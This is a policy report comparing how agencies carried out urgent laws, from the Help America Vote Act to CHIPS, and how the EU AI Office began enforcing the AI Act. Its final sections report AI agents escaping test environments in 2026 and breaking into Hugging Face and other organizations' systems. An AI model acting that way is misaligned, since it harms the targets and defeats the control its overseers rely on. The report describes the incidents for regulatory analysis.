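After the 2000 presidential result depended for weeks on how Florida officials read half-punched ballot cards, Congress wanted the old voting equipment replaced rather than grandfathered. The Help America Vote Act of October 2002 offered states money to replace punch-card and lever machines and set new requirements for voting systems. Congress appropriated about $3 billion for this and related improvements in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)*.

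The act also created the Election Assistance Commission, which was to update the federal standards for voting machines, have laboratories test machines against them and advise states. The table compares the act's timetable with what happened.

| Step | Date in the act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint four commissioners | February 2003 | December 2003 |
| Issue federal guidance on voting systems | January 2004 | The commission opened that month and adopted new guidelines in December 2005 |
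| States replace punch-card and lever machines | November 2004, or 2006 with a waiver | Dates unchanged |
| All voting systems meet the new requirements | January 2006 | Date unchanged |

The commission had $1.2 million for its first year, according to GAO's *Elections* (2005). By the end of August 2005, states had received about $2.5 billion, but the new guidelines were still a draft. Many states bought electronic machines that recorded votes directly, often without a paper ballot. The share of registered voters using these machines rose from 12 percent in 2000 to 29 percent in 2004.

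GAO's review of more than 80 reports on electronic voting described serious flaws in some machines. On one model, a person could alter the file that defined the ballot so that votes for one candidate counted for another. On another, supervisors' cards used the same personal identification number nationwide. GAO cautioned that many of the findings concerned particular models and that experts disagreed about how common the problems were. Election officials said that nobody had ever proved a case of fraud by tampering with such machines. But GAO found that some of the weaknesses had led to lost or miscounted votes in real elections.

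States could not wait for better standards. Theisen (2005), in *Is HAVA Being Abused?*, complained that the Justice Department was holding states to their deadlines even though the federal government had missed its own. Theisen was a campaigner, but the dates support the complaint.

Late appointments and a tiny budget slowed the commission, which adopted the guidelines 23 months after it opened. If the commissioners had taken office on time and worked at the same pace, they would have finished in early 2005, less than a year before the states' final deadline. The commission also gave manufacturers two years before the guidelines took effect. Even a commission appointed on time would therefore have been too late for most of the purchases, because Congress had started the payments and the work on standards at about the same time.

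Congress also deliberately made the commission weak. Members disagreed over whether Washington should be able to give orders to the states, which run elections, and they settled on an agency that mostly offers help. Representative Robert Ney, one of the law's main architects, said the commission's purpose was "not to dictate solutions or hand down bureaucratic mandates". It can make binding rules only on a voter registration form and on reports about registration. Its guidelines are voluntary under federal law, but many states require them.

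The act set one firm technical standard, a maximum error rate for counting ballots. Congress took it from federal standards written in 1990, and it was still the legal limit in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA)*.

The commission was slow to catch up. In 2008 its program for certifying machines still needed to be more fully defined and implemented, according to GAO's *Federal Program for Certifying Voting Systems Needs to Be Further Defined* (2008). The commission needs three votes to adopt new guidelines, and it had too few members to do so from December 2010 to January 2015 and again for about ten months from March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission*. During part of the first gap, the Senate stopped confirming nominees, and House appropriators repeatedly proposed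 cutting or abolishing the commission's funding. In 2026 one commissioner resigned in April and the other three effectively lost their posts in July, so the commission had no members as of September 1.

### Which early decisions proved reversible?

States reversed their purchases of paperless voting machines fairly quickly. Florida, which had bought touchscreens after 2000, ordered its counties back to paper ballots in 2007, and most other states that had gone paperless followed over the next 15 years or so. In 2018 Congress provided another $380 million for elections, partly to replace paperless machines. States could make these changes because voting machines wear out within a decade or two and belonged to governments that voters could pressure. They also didn't have to wait for the commission, because the 2002 act let them set stricter rules of their own. Some proposed federal AI laws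 would preempt state rules, which would take away that option.

Taxpayers paid twice, however, and some votes could not be recovered. In Sarasota County, Florida, about 18,000 electronic ballots in 2006 recorded no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Officials had no paper ballots from those machines to check.

Legal exemptions lasted much longer, because they continued until an agency acted on each product. The FDA eventually worked through 170 types of device, but the EPA has no prospect of doing the same for tens of thousands of chemicals. If Congress had given each exemption an end date, companies would have been under pressure to produce data before then. But an agency that could not process the applications might have had to take useful devices off the market, including some that the FDA later moved to a lower class. Congress would probably have extended the date before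 letting that happen.

Congress was also slow to change the powers it first gave agencies. It took 40 years to remove the test that had defeated the asbestos ban, although the problem had been clear since 1991. The Election Assistance Commission still has no general power to make rules, 24 years after the compromise that created it.

Physical results are the hardest to reverse. Recalling a hip implant stops surgeons from using it, but a patient whose implant has failed needs another operation. Asbestos already in walls and pipes stays there until somebody pays to remove it.

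## When has an urgent law been carried out well, and must capacity come first?

The FDA carried out an urgent 1962 drug law quickly and competently, and its drug reviewers were already doing much of what the law required. The agency knew very little about medical devices in 1976, when Congress exempted some of them, and it took 43 years to settle the last of the exempt devices.

### The drug reviewers of 1962

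The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe from 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, but officials could delay it by demanding more data, according to an FDA history of its drug reviews. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency the month before, repeatedly asked for more because she found the safety evidence thin. Merrell was still answering her questions when a German doctor linked the drug to birth defects in November 1961. The company withdrew its application the following March.

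President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments on October 10, 1962. They required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). They also ended automatic approval, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. Under the chemicals law of 1976, by contrast, a company could go ahead if the regulator did nothing.

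In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the amendments largely wrote existing practice into law. During the 1950s, FDA reviewers had begun asking whether drugs worked, because they could not judge a risky drug safe without knowing its benefits. They had also been pressing companies for better trials. The agency proposed detailed rules for testing drugs on people in August 1962, two months before the law passed, and finalized them in January 1963. The rules set out the three phases of testing that drug companies still use. Few of the agencies described in the earlier sections moved as fast, and those that did mostly relied on industry's text or left the details for later.

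In 1960 the FDA had seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing new drugs. They could keep up with new applications, but the law also required the agency to check whether every drug it had approved for safety alone since 1938 also worked, a process described in the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to do the first assessment, and the academy recruited 30 panels of outside experts. The FDA then acted on their findings so slowly that the American Public Health Association sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered a timetable. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Patients therefore kept buying some ineffective drugs for two decades after the law banned new ones.

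Critics think the law did more harm than good by keeping useful drugs off the market. Econlib, a free-market economics website, describes a 1974 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after. Peltzman blamed the new rules for much of the fall. A comparison of two decades cannot rule out other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds, and the old total included drugs that did not work. But longer testing does delay good drugs, and an agency can carry out a law efficiently even when the law does harm.

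### An anthrax vaccine on a two-year deadline

After someone mailed anthrax spores to news offices and senators in 2001, the government wanted a better vaccine than the existing one, which took six doses over 18 months. No private market for a new vaccine existed, so Congress offered to create one. It set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases in a 2004 spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. It then passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004, which governed how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would spend the money, relaxed the rules on purchasing and hiring, and let officials sign contracts up to eight years before they expected a product to be licensed.

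Most crisis statutes leave the agency waiting for money, but HHS had plenty of money and too little skill in judging what it was buying. In November 2004 it agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses, with the first 25 million due in two years. The contract was worth almost a sixth of the ten-year fund.

GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) explains why VaxGen's vaccine contract failed. VaxGen had not yet worked out how to keep the vaccine stable or make it in bulk, and industry experts told GAO that even a large manufacturer could not have met the terms. HHS officials said they had felt they needed to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. They had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, but had based that figure on their own impressions rather than a standard method of judging a product's maturity. VaxGen signed even though it knew its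 chances were poor. Nobody, including the FDA, knew what tests the vaccine would have to pass before doctors could use it in an emergency, because the FDA wrote that guidance later.

The contract paid VaxGen nothing until it delivered. This protected taxpayers but left a company with little money to fund years of development alone. Large drug companies had mostly stayed away. In November 2006 the FDA halted a planned trial because it feared the vaccine would lose strength during the study, and HHS canceled the contract on December 19.

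President Bush signed a law to repair the program on the same day that HHS canceled VaxGen's contract (CIDRAP News, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006). The law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) inside HHS and let it pay companies as they reached agreed stages of development. BARDA's staff could now support a product through the risky middle years and stop paying if it failed.

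When Covid-19 arrived, BARDA had been doing this for 13 years. It agreed to back Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in March 2020 and Moderna's in April, and the FDA authorized the first Covid vaccines that December. BARDA deserves only part of the credit. The Defense Department handled much of the contracting, government scientists had studied related viruses for years, and Pfizer took an advance order but no federal development money. BARDA had also made poor choices. In 2012 it chose a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions as a reserve factory for emergencies, and in 2021 workers there ruined about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. A new anthrax vaccine that needed only two doses did not win approval until 2023. Still, by 2020 the government had people who knew how to buy a vaccine that did not yet exist, which it had lacked in 2004.

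### A semiconductor office with money from the start

A chip shortage during the pandemic stopped production lines at car plants and reminded Congress how much the country relied on factories in Taiwan. Congress had authorized grants for US chip factories in January 2021 but did not provide the money until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. In the meantime, the Commerce Department asked companies what they needed. The 2022 law provided $39 billion for factories and let the department spend up to 2 percent of it on running the program. It also let the department hire up to 25 specialists outside the civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

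The new CHIPS Program Office opened its first competition for funding in February 2023, less than seven months after the law passed. In September 2023 it finished its main rule, which limits how much companies that take the money can expand in China. It recruited bankers, investors and people from the chip industry, who could negotiate with companies such as Intel as equals. This offers some support for the idea that better pay attracts scarce experts, but 25 special posts are too few to prove it, and many recruits probably came to work on a large and popular program for a few years.

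Critics complained that the money moved slowly and came with too many conditions. Applicants for more than $150 million had to explain how they would provide child care for their workers. The columnist Ezra Klein argued in 2023 that such requirements gave one program too many aims. The office completed its first factory award in September 2024, 25 months after the law passed, and then rushed to finish most of the others before President Biden left office. By January 2025 it had committed more than $30 billion.

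President Trump asked Congress to scrap the law in March 2025. Congress did not, but the office lost dozens of staff and became part of a new investment unit at the Commerce Department. That August the government converted Intel's unpaid grants, along with money from a related military program, into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The office had shown that the government can build expertise after a law passes if the law comes with money and hiring powers. It also had an easier job than a regulator, because companies wanted what it offered and had a strong incentive to supply information.

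### The cases compared

The table lists the cases in date order. Some agencies' first important step was a contract or a program rather than a rule, so the fourth column gives the nearest equivalent.

| Shock | Law | State of the agency | Time to first major rule or equivalent | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Agricultural Adjustment Act, 1933 | New, inside an expert department | About 2 months (cotton program) | Favored better-off farmers |
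| Depression | National Industrial Recovery Act, 1933 | New, no staff | 4 months (major industry codes) | Industry wrote the rules |
| Thalidomide | Drug Amendments, 1962 | Small, but already doing similar work | 3 months | Old drugs took over 20 years to review |
| Road deaths | Car safety law, 1966 | New | Under 5 months | Rules mostly matched what better carmakers did |
| Workplace deaths | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | New | Under a year | Weak limits became permanent |
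| Kepone poisonings | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Established, new task | 13 years (asbestos ban) | Exempted 62,000 chemicals |
| Dalkon Shield | Medical Device Amendments, 1976 | Established, new task | 43 years (last exempt types) | High-risk devices avoided full review |
| Firestone tires | TREAD Act, 2000 | Established, few analysts | 20 months | Missed the GM ignition defect |
| September 11 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 2001 | New, 12 employees | 12 months (federal screeners) | Cost and vetting |
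| 2000 election | Help America Vote Act, 2002 | New, tiny budget | About 3 years | States bought machines first |
| Anthrax letters | Project BioShield Act, 2004 | Established, inexperienced buyer | 4 months (first large contract) | Contract collapsed |
| September 11 | Chemical plant security law, 2006 | New office | 6 months | No plans approved for over 5 years |
| Financial crisis | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 (CFTC) | Established, new task | 15 months (position limits) | Court threw the rule out |
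| 737 MAX crashes | Aircraft certification law, 2020 | Established, dependent on Boeing | 3 years (expert panel's report) | Oversight still weak in 2024 |
| Cyberattacks | CIRCIA, 2022 | Established, new to regulating | Over 4½ years, still unfinished | Reporting duties not in force |
| Chip shortage | CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | New, well funded | 13 months | Slow awards, terms later changed |

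How quickly an agency issues its first rule is a poor measure of how well a law worked. The chemical plant office met its six-month deadline but then could not apply its rule. The industrial codes of 1933 came quickly and collapsed within two years.

An agency's age is also a poor guide to how well it will carry out an urgent law. Several established agencies failed because their experience was related to the new task but didn't cover it. The CFTC knew futures but not swaps, and the FDA knew drugs but not devices. In the better cases, the staff had already worked on the problem, as the drug reviewers had in 1962 and the Agriculture Department's economists had in 1933. Airport screening and chip grants went reasonably well without that preparation, but TSA could train its recruits in a few weeks and the CHIPS office could hire professional dealmakers.

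### Why politicians leave weak agencies weak

The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty offer a theory of what happens when politicians hand a law to an agency that cannot carry it out reliably. Their *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) sets out the argument for governments with weak bureaucracies in general, and their *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* applies a closely related model to Congress.

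The model places policies on a line. A legislature, a president and an agency each have a favorite point, and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between that point and the result. The legislature writes a law that allows any result within a range, and the president signs or vetoes it. The agency then aims at a point, but the result can miss by up to Ω in either direction, so a larger Ω means a less capable agency. Courts or oversight may move the result to the president's favorite point, with probability β, or to the legislature's, with probability γ. An agency whose result falls outside the legal range is caught with probability γ and incurs a penalty δ.

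A clumsy agency costs politicians something in an obvious way, because its results are erratic. Huber and McCarty call this the efficiency effect. The *compliance effect* is less obvious. An agency that often breaks the law by accident gains little protection from trying to obey it, so it has less reason to give up the policy it prefers. When the expected penalty is small, the furthest a law can move the agency from its favorite point is

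γδ / [2(1 − β − γ)Ω].

If Ω doubles, that distance halves.

Suppose the legislature and president both want a policy of 0 and the agency wants 0.5, with β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and δ = 3.5. Let Ω be 1 for an able agency and 2 for a clumsy one. A law can move the able agency by 0.5, so it aims exactly where the politicians want. The law can move the clumsy agency by only 0.25, so its aim is off by 0.25 even before any accident happens. The politicians' expected loss under the law is about 0.12 with the able agency and 0.51 with the clumsy one. They will therefore pass the law with an able agency if existing policy is more than about 0.34 from what they want, but with a clumsy agency only if it is more than 0.71 away.

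The model doesn't include disasters, but it suggests why Congress gives urgent work to unready agencies. If a disaster convinces politicians that existing policy is 0.8 away from what they want, they gain by passing the law even with the clumsy agency, though only about a quarter as much as they would with the able one.

Huber and McCarty also conclude that laws for weak agencies must leave them more freedom, because an agency that can't meet detailed instructions may ignore them. The chemical plant law fits this conclusion, since Congress left most of the design to the department, but the airport law does not, since it set exact dates and training hours and TSA largely complied.

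The 2004 article's gloomiest result is that politicians with weak agencies have little incentive to improve them. The companion chapter is more hopeful about the United States and finds that both parties there should prefer capable officials, even ones who disagree with them. Its evidence is the civil-service reform of 1883. Changes to federal law rose from about 240 per Congress in the decade before the reform to about 340 in the decade after, and later to more than 1,300 as merit hiring spread. Huber and McCarty say this does not prove causation. The model also assumes that politicians understand a policy's likely effects as well as the agency does, which is rarely true of vaccines or aircraft software.

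### Does the alarm have to come first?

One objection to building capacity first is that it is hard to get money from Congress to prepare for a disaster that has not happened. Agencies recruit for a mission, and appropriators pay for duties that the law already imposes, so an office of experts without a law behind it is an easy target for budget cuts. On this view, capacity can only come after a crisis and then a law, and telling Congress to build the agency first amounts to telling it to do nothing.

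The successful cases support this view more than they first seem to. The FDA had reviewers in 1960 because of the 1938 law, which Congress passed after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. BARDA exists because of the anthrax letters and the failure that followed them. In both cases, one crisis led the government to build the capacity it used in the next. Congress also authorized the chip program 19 months before it was alarmed enough to fund it.

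The Agriculture Department is a counterexample, because its economists had collected farm records for decades as part of their ordinary work. Even when alarm brought money for staff, the agency needed years to do the job well. BARDA was less than two and a half years old when the swine flu pandemic began in spring 2009, and most of the vaccine arrived after the worst wave had passed. So the objection explains why capacity usually comes late, but it doesn't make late capacity any more effective. It also leaves out cheap preparation, such as the FDA using its existing staff to write its testing rules before the 1962 law passed.

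### Should crisis laws expire?

If Congress is going to legislate in a hurry anyway, it could at least plan to review the law later. The legal scholar Roberta Romano makes this case for financial laws in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). She argues that legislators in a crisis feel compelled to act before anyone understands the cause, so they pass proposals that advocates had already prepared. The laws are then hard to correct, because a repeal must get through both chambers and past the president. Other scholars call such laws "bubble laws", a view that *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes.

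Her remedy is a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress passes it again. She suggests five or six years. An expiry date alone would encourage Congress to renew the law without scrutiny, so she would also have the law set the tests for judging it and fund a panel of independent experts to apply them. If the congressional committees did not act on the panel's recommendation, it would go to a vote of the full House and Senate automatically.

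John Coffee, another law professor, thinks a sunset would let the industry win. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that financial companies beat investors in ordinary times because the companies are few and organized, while investors are numerous and scattered. Only a crisis lets reformers rally enough people to win. Afterwards enforcement softens and Congress trims the law, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that rushed laws contain mistakes but says the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly. A sunset would make reformers win the same fight again after the public had stopped paying attention.

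Romano replies that Coffee cannot claim both that industry controls the later stages and that the later stages fix mistakes sensibly. She adds that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are well organized too, and that industry would find a public review in Congress harder to control than quiet changes inside an agency. They also disagree about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom and led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls. Coffee says regulators and Congress cut the audits back quickly, but Romano points out that the smallest companies waited eight years for an exemption.

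Later events partly support Coffee. By 2018 Congress had raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest Dodd-Frank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and regulators had never adopted the planned limits on bankers' bonuses. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, thinks the first threshold was probably too low and the second may be too high. But the cycle he describes may not hold generally. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by importance with a citation-based method and found that crises explain major securities laws well but major banking laws much less well. Congress can evidently pass some important technical laws in calm periods.

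Evidence on sunset provisions is thin. Romano cites the 35 state legislatures that adopted them for agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews closed some minor bodies and improved others, though she concedes that the studies are few and mostly qualitative. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters promise and damage the legislative process. The CFTC began in 1974 with an expiry date. Its authorization lapsed in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency for years without renewing it.

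The chemical plant program shows a greater danger, which is that the obstacles Romano says protect bad laws from repeal also make it harder to renew good ones. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing the extension without debate, and the program lapsed. The automatic vote Romano proposes might have saved it.

Timing a review is also harder when the agency is unready. A five-year deadline for CIRCIA would fall in March 2027, perhaps only weeks after companies first had to report. A review then could assess how slowly the agency had worked but not whether the reports were useful. For the chemical program, however, a review in 2011 would have exposed the lack of approved plans without a leaked memo. Setting two dates would be better, one for an early check on staffing and progress and another for a decision on the law itself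 some years after its main rule takes effect. If Congress did not act on the second date, the rule could stay in force while the agency's budget came up for a compulsory vote.

### What sixteen chosen cases can show

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. TSA and the CHIPS office show that capacity does not always have to exist before the law, and the FAA shows that an agency with experts can still fail. A case can also show how a failure happened if an auditor has reconstructed it step by step, as GAO did with VaxGen.

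Readers cannot estimate from these cases how often urgent laws fail, because the selection favored unready agencies. They also cannot estimate how much an extra 50 specialists would have helped. Audit records add to the bias because Congress asks GAO to examine troubled programs more often than ones that run smoothly, so quiet successes leave fewer records. Judgments of success also depend on the standard used. The FDA of 1962 looks excellent if the test is whether it kept dangerous drugs off the market, but much less so to someone who waited years for a good one.

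Comparisons that hold something constant, such as the year or the agency, are more convincing. The farm and industrial programs both began in 1933. The FDA handled drugs in 1962 and devices in 1976 under similar instructions to keep unsafe products from patients. HHS handled its purchase of anthrax vaccine badly in 2004 and its vaccine purchases much better in 2020. In each pair, the side with relevant expertise did better, which is fairly strong support for building expertise early. But the pairs also differed in other ways. The farm program made payments, and old devices had an open-ended exemption. HHS had far more money in 2020 than in 2004, and several large manufacturers were eager to take part, so the vaccine comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from experienced buyers rather than better sellers.

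## What has happened where frontier AI laws are already in force?

The European Union gave the regulator of its AI law two years to prepare, longer than most of the deadlines Congress set in the earlier cases. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. From August 2, 2025, it imposed duties on companies that provide *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce those duties only from August 2, 2026. It enforces them through the AI Office it set up in 2024.

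The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and no disaster prompted it. But the act's rules on models were a reaction to the unexpected launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Lawmakers had planned to regulate only applications of AI, and the launch led them to add the underlying models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). They therefore wrote the most technical part of the law late, for an office that did not yet exist.

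The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order changes to them. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whereas the 1976 exemption for old medical devices had no end date. The delay has little effect at the frontier, because companies there replace their best models every few months.

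### A code from outside experts

The act describes the duties in general terms, so companies needed something more precise to follow. The European Commission (2024) scheduled a code of practice for early May 2025, nine months after the act entered into force. The code came out on July 10, about ten weeks late. The delay was short, but it left companies only 23 days to study the final text before the duties began.

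Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code. They wrote separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office organized the work and consulted the companies. This way, the office didn't have to wait until it had hired its own drafters or rely on industry's text, which had caused OSHA so much trouble. Because the office's staff followed the debate while the code was being written, they probably understand it better than OSHA's staff understood the hygienists' list in 1971.

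The code is voluntary. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and X signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. To encourage signing, the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more questions, as Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

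Companies are also supposed to use external evaluators to test their riskiest models, but the code does not settle how independent and how qualified those evaluators should be. The Boeing case makes that gap worrying. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts about it, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), and it planned a workshop on the question for mid-July, less than three weeks before enforcement began.

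### Hiring in Brussels

In autumn 2025 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year. It had attracted some good researchers, including one from Google, but still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons for the difficulty. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission employs only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Recent posts paid between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while leading AI companies offered technical staff packages in the millions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can pay more and hire people of nearly any nationality, had grown to about 250 people in two years.

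By July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38, Soares reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the safety team had more than 40, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On either count, the two teams have fewer than 80 people to deal with the world's model developers, while the FAA had 47 to oversee Boeing alone. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 for this work by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two teams.

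The 38 posts the EU proposed for monitoring AI companies had no secure funding on the day its new powers began. Soares reports that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), which the Associated Press published on July 31, days after the first reports of escaped AI agents, makes the team sound ready to start. It reports that the EU was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. The two accounts differ in the same way that authorizing posts differs from appropriating money for them.

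The office's work had also grown. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus made it responsible for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people for these tasks, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). When it took on the tasks in August 2026, its total staff had grown by about 20 since the previous autumn.

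The European Commission brought in outside experts late, but in time for enforcement of the AI Act. It appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On July 31 it announced its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Applications for that job had closed about 19 months earlier, in December 2024.

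The rules for using the new powers took effect eight days late. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to a company's models, including their source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It gives a company at least 21 days to answer an accusation, in at most 50 pages. It also requires the Commission to examine outside evaluators' contracts with AI companies over at least the previous year. The Commission published the regulation on July 21, and it took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The delay mattered little because a fine is the last step in a long procedure.

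### Rules that Europe postponed

Most of the act concerns AI products rather than the models inside them. Its strictest product rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and lending, and national authorities enforce most of them. Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025: one to check products on the market, and one to approve the private bodies that certify them. A week before the deadline, most states were behind, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries, according to Marcelin (2026) in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) counted nine states that had named both authorities, 12 that had got part of the way and six that had named none.

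All nine gave the job to existing ministries or regulators. Poland, which wants to create a new commission for AI, was still passing its law in June. The European Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that names no authority, but proceedings would not give the state any inspectors.

The technical standards were late too. Companies were meant to follow these standards to show that their high-risk products complied with the act. The Commission had asked the private European standards bodies writing them to finish by April 2025. That September, Virkkunen opposed any delay to the act and insisted that the standards be ready and the national authorities in place, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But two months later the Commission proposed a delay that depended on when the standards and certifying bodies were ready.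 The table compares the act's dates with what happened.

| Step | Date set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | April 2025 | Unfinished when the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
| Code of practice | Early May 2025 | July 10, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | On time |
| National authorities | August 2, 2025 | Nine of 27 states had named both by June 2026 |
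| Commission's enforcement powers | August 2, 2026 | On time |
| Procedure for evaluations and fines | Needed by August 2, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
| High-risk rules | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The EU postponed the deadline before it passed because the enforcers were not ready, which Congress rarely does. Companies did not have to comply with rules that nobody could yet explain in detail. But people rejected by software for a job or a loan will wait at least 16 months longer for the act's protection, and more such software will be in use by then. The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces them and needed neither the standards nor the national authorities.

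### The agents that escaped

The new powers got their first test almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On July 31, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests.

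The EU's AI Office took its first formal step in August, when it sent information requests to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a smaller group of leading developers received questions about security. The security questions covered how a company stops people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access it gives outside testers and how it monitors a model after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the office had already been in close contact with them.

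OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews first reported the inquiry in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin gives the details in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On October 9 the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss losses of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

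Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By December 6, four months after its powers began, the Commission had not opened a case.

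That is a normal pace for the Commission. Its closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms whose main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and then against several other companies, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing that law had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. If the AI investigations open in December or January, the smaller office will have started about as quickly.

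### Does the act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission's harder problem is legal, because the act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act does not apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

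The act's text partly supports each side. The duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from developing a model, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agent to leave the laboratory. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned researchers not to assume that the exceptions protect them.

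The strength of the Commission's case may depend on whether the models in the tests were already on sale, since a company can hardly claim an exclusion for pre-release work on a model it has released. It may also depend on whether the agents hit any organization in the EU, which the Commission has asked about. The companies may also argue about timing, because the breaches happened while the duties applied but before the Commission could fine anyone.

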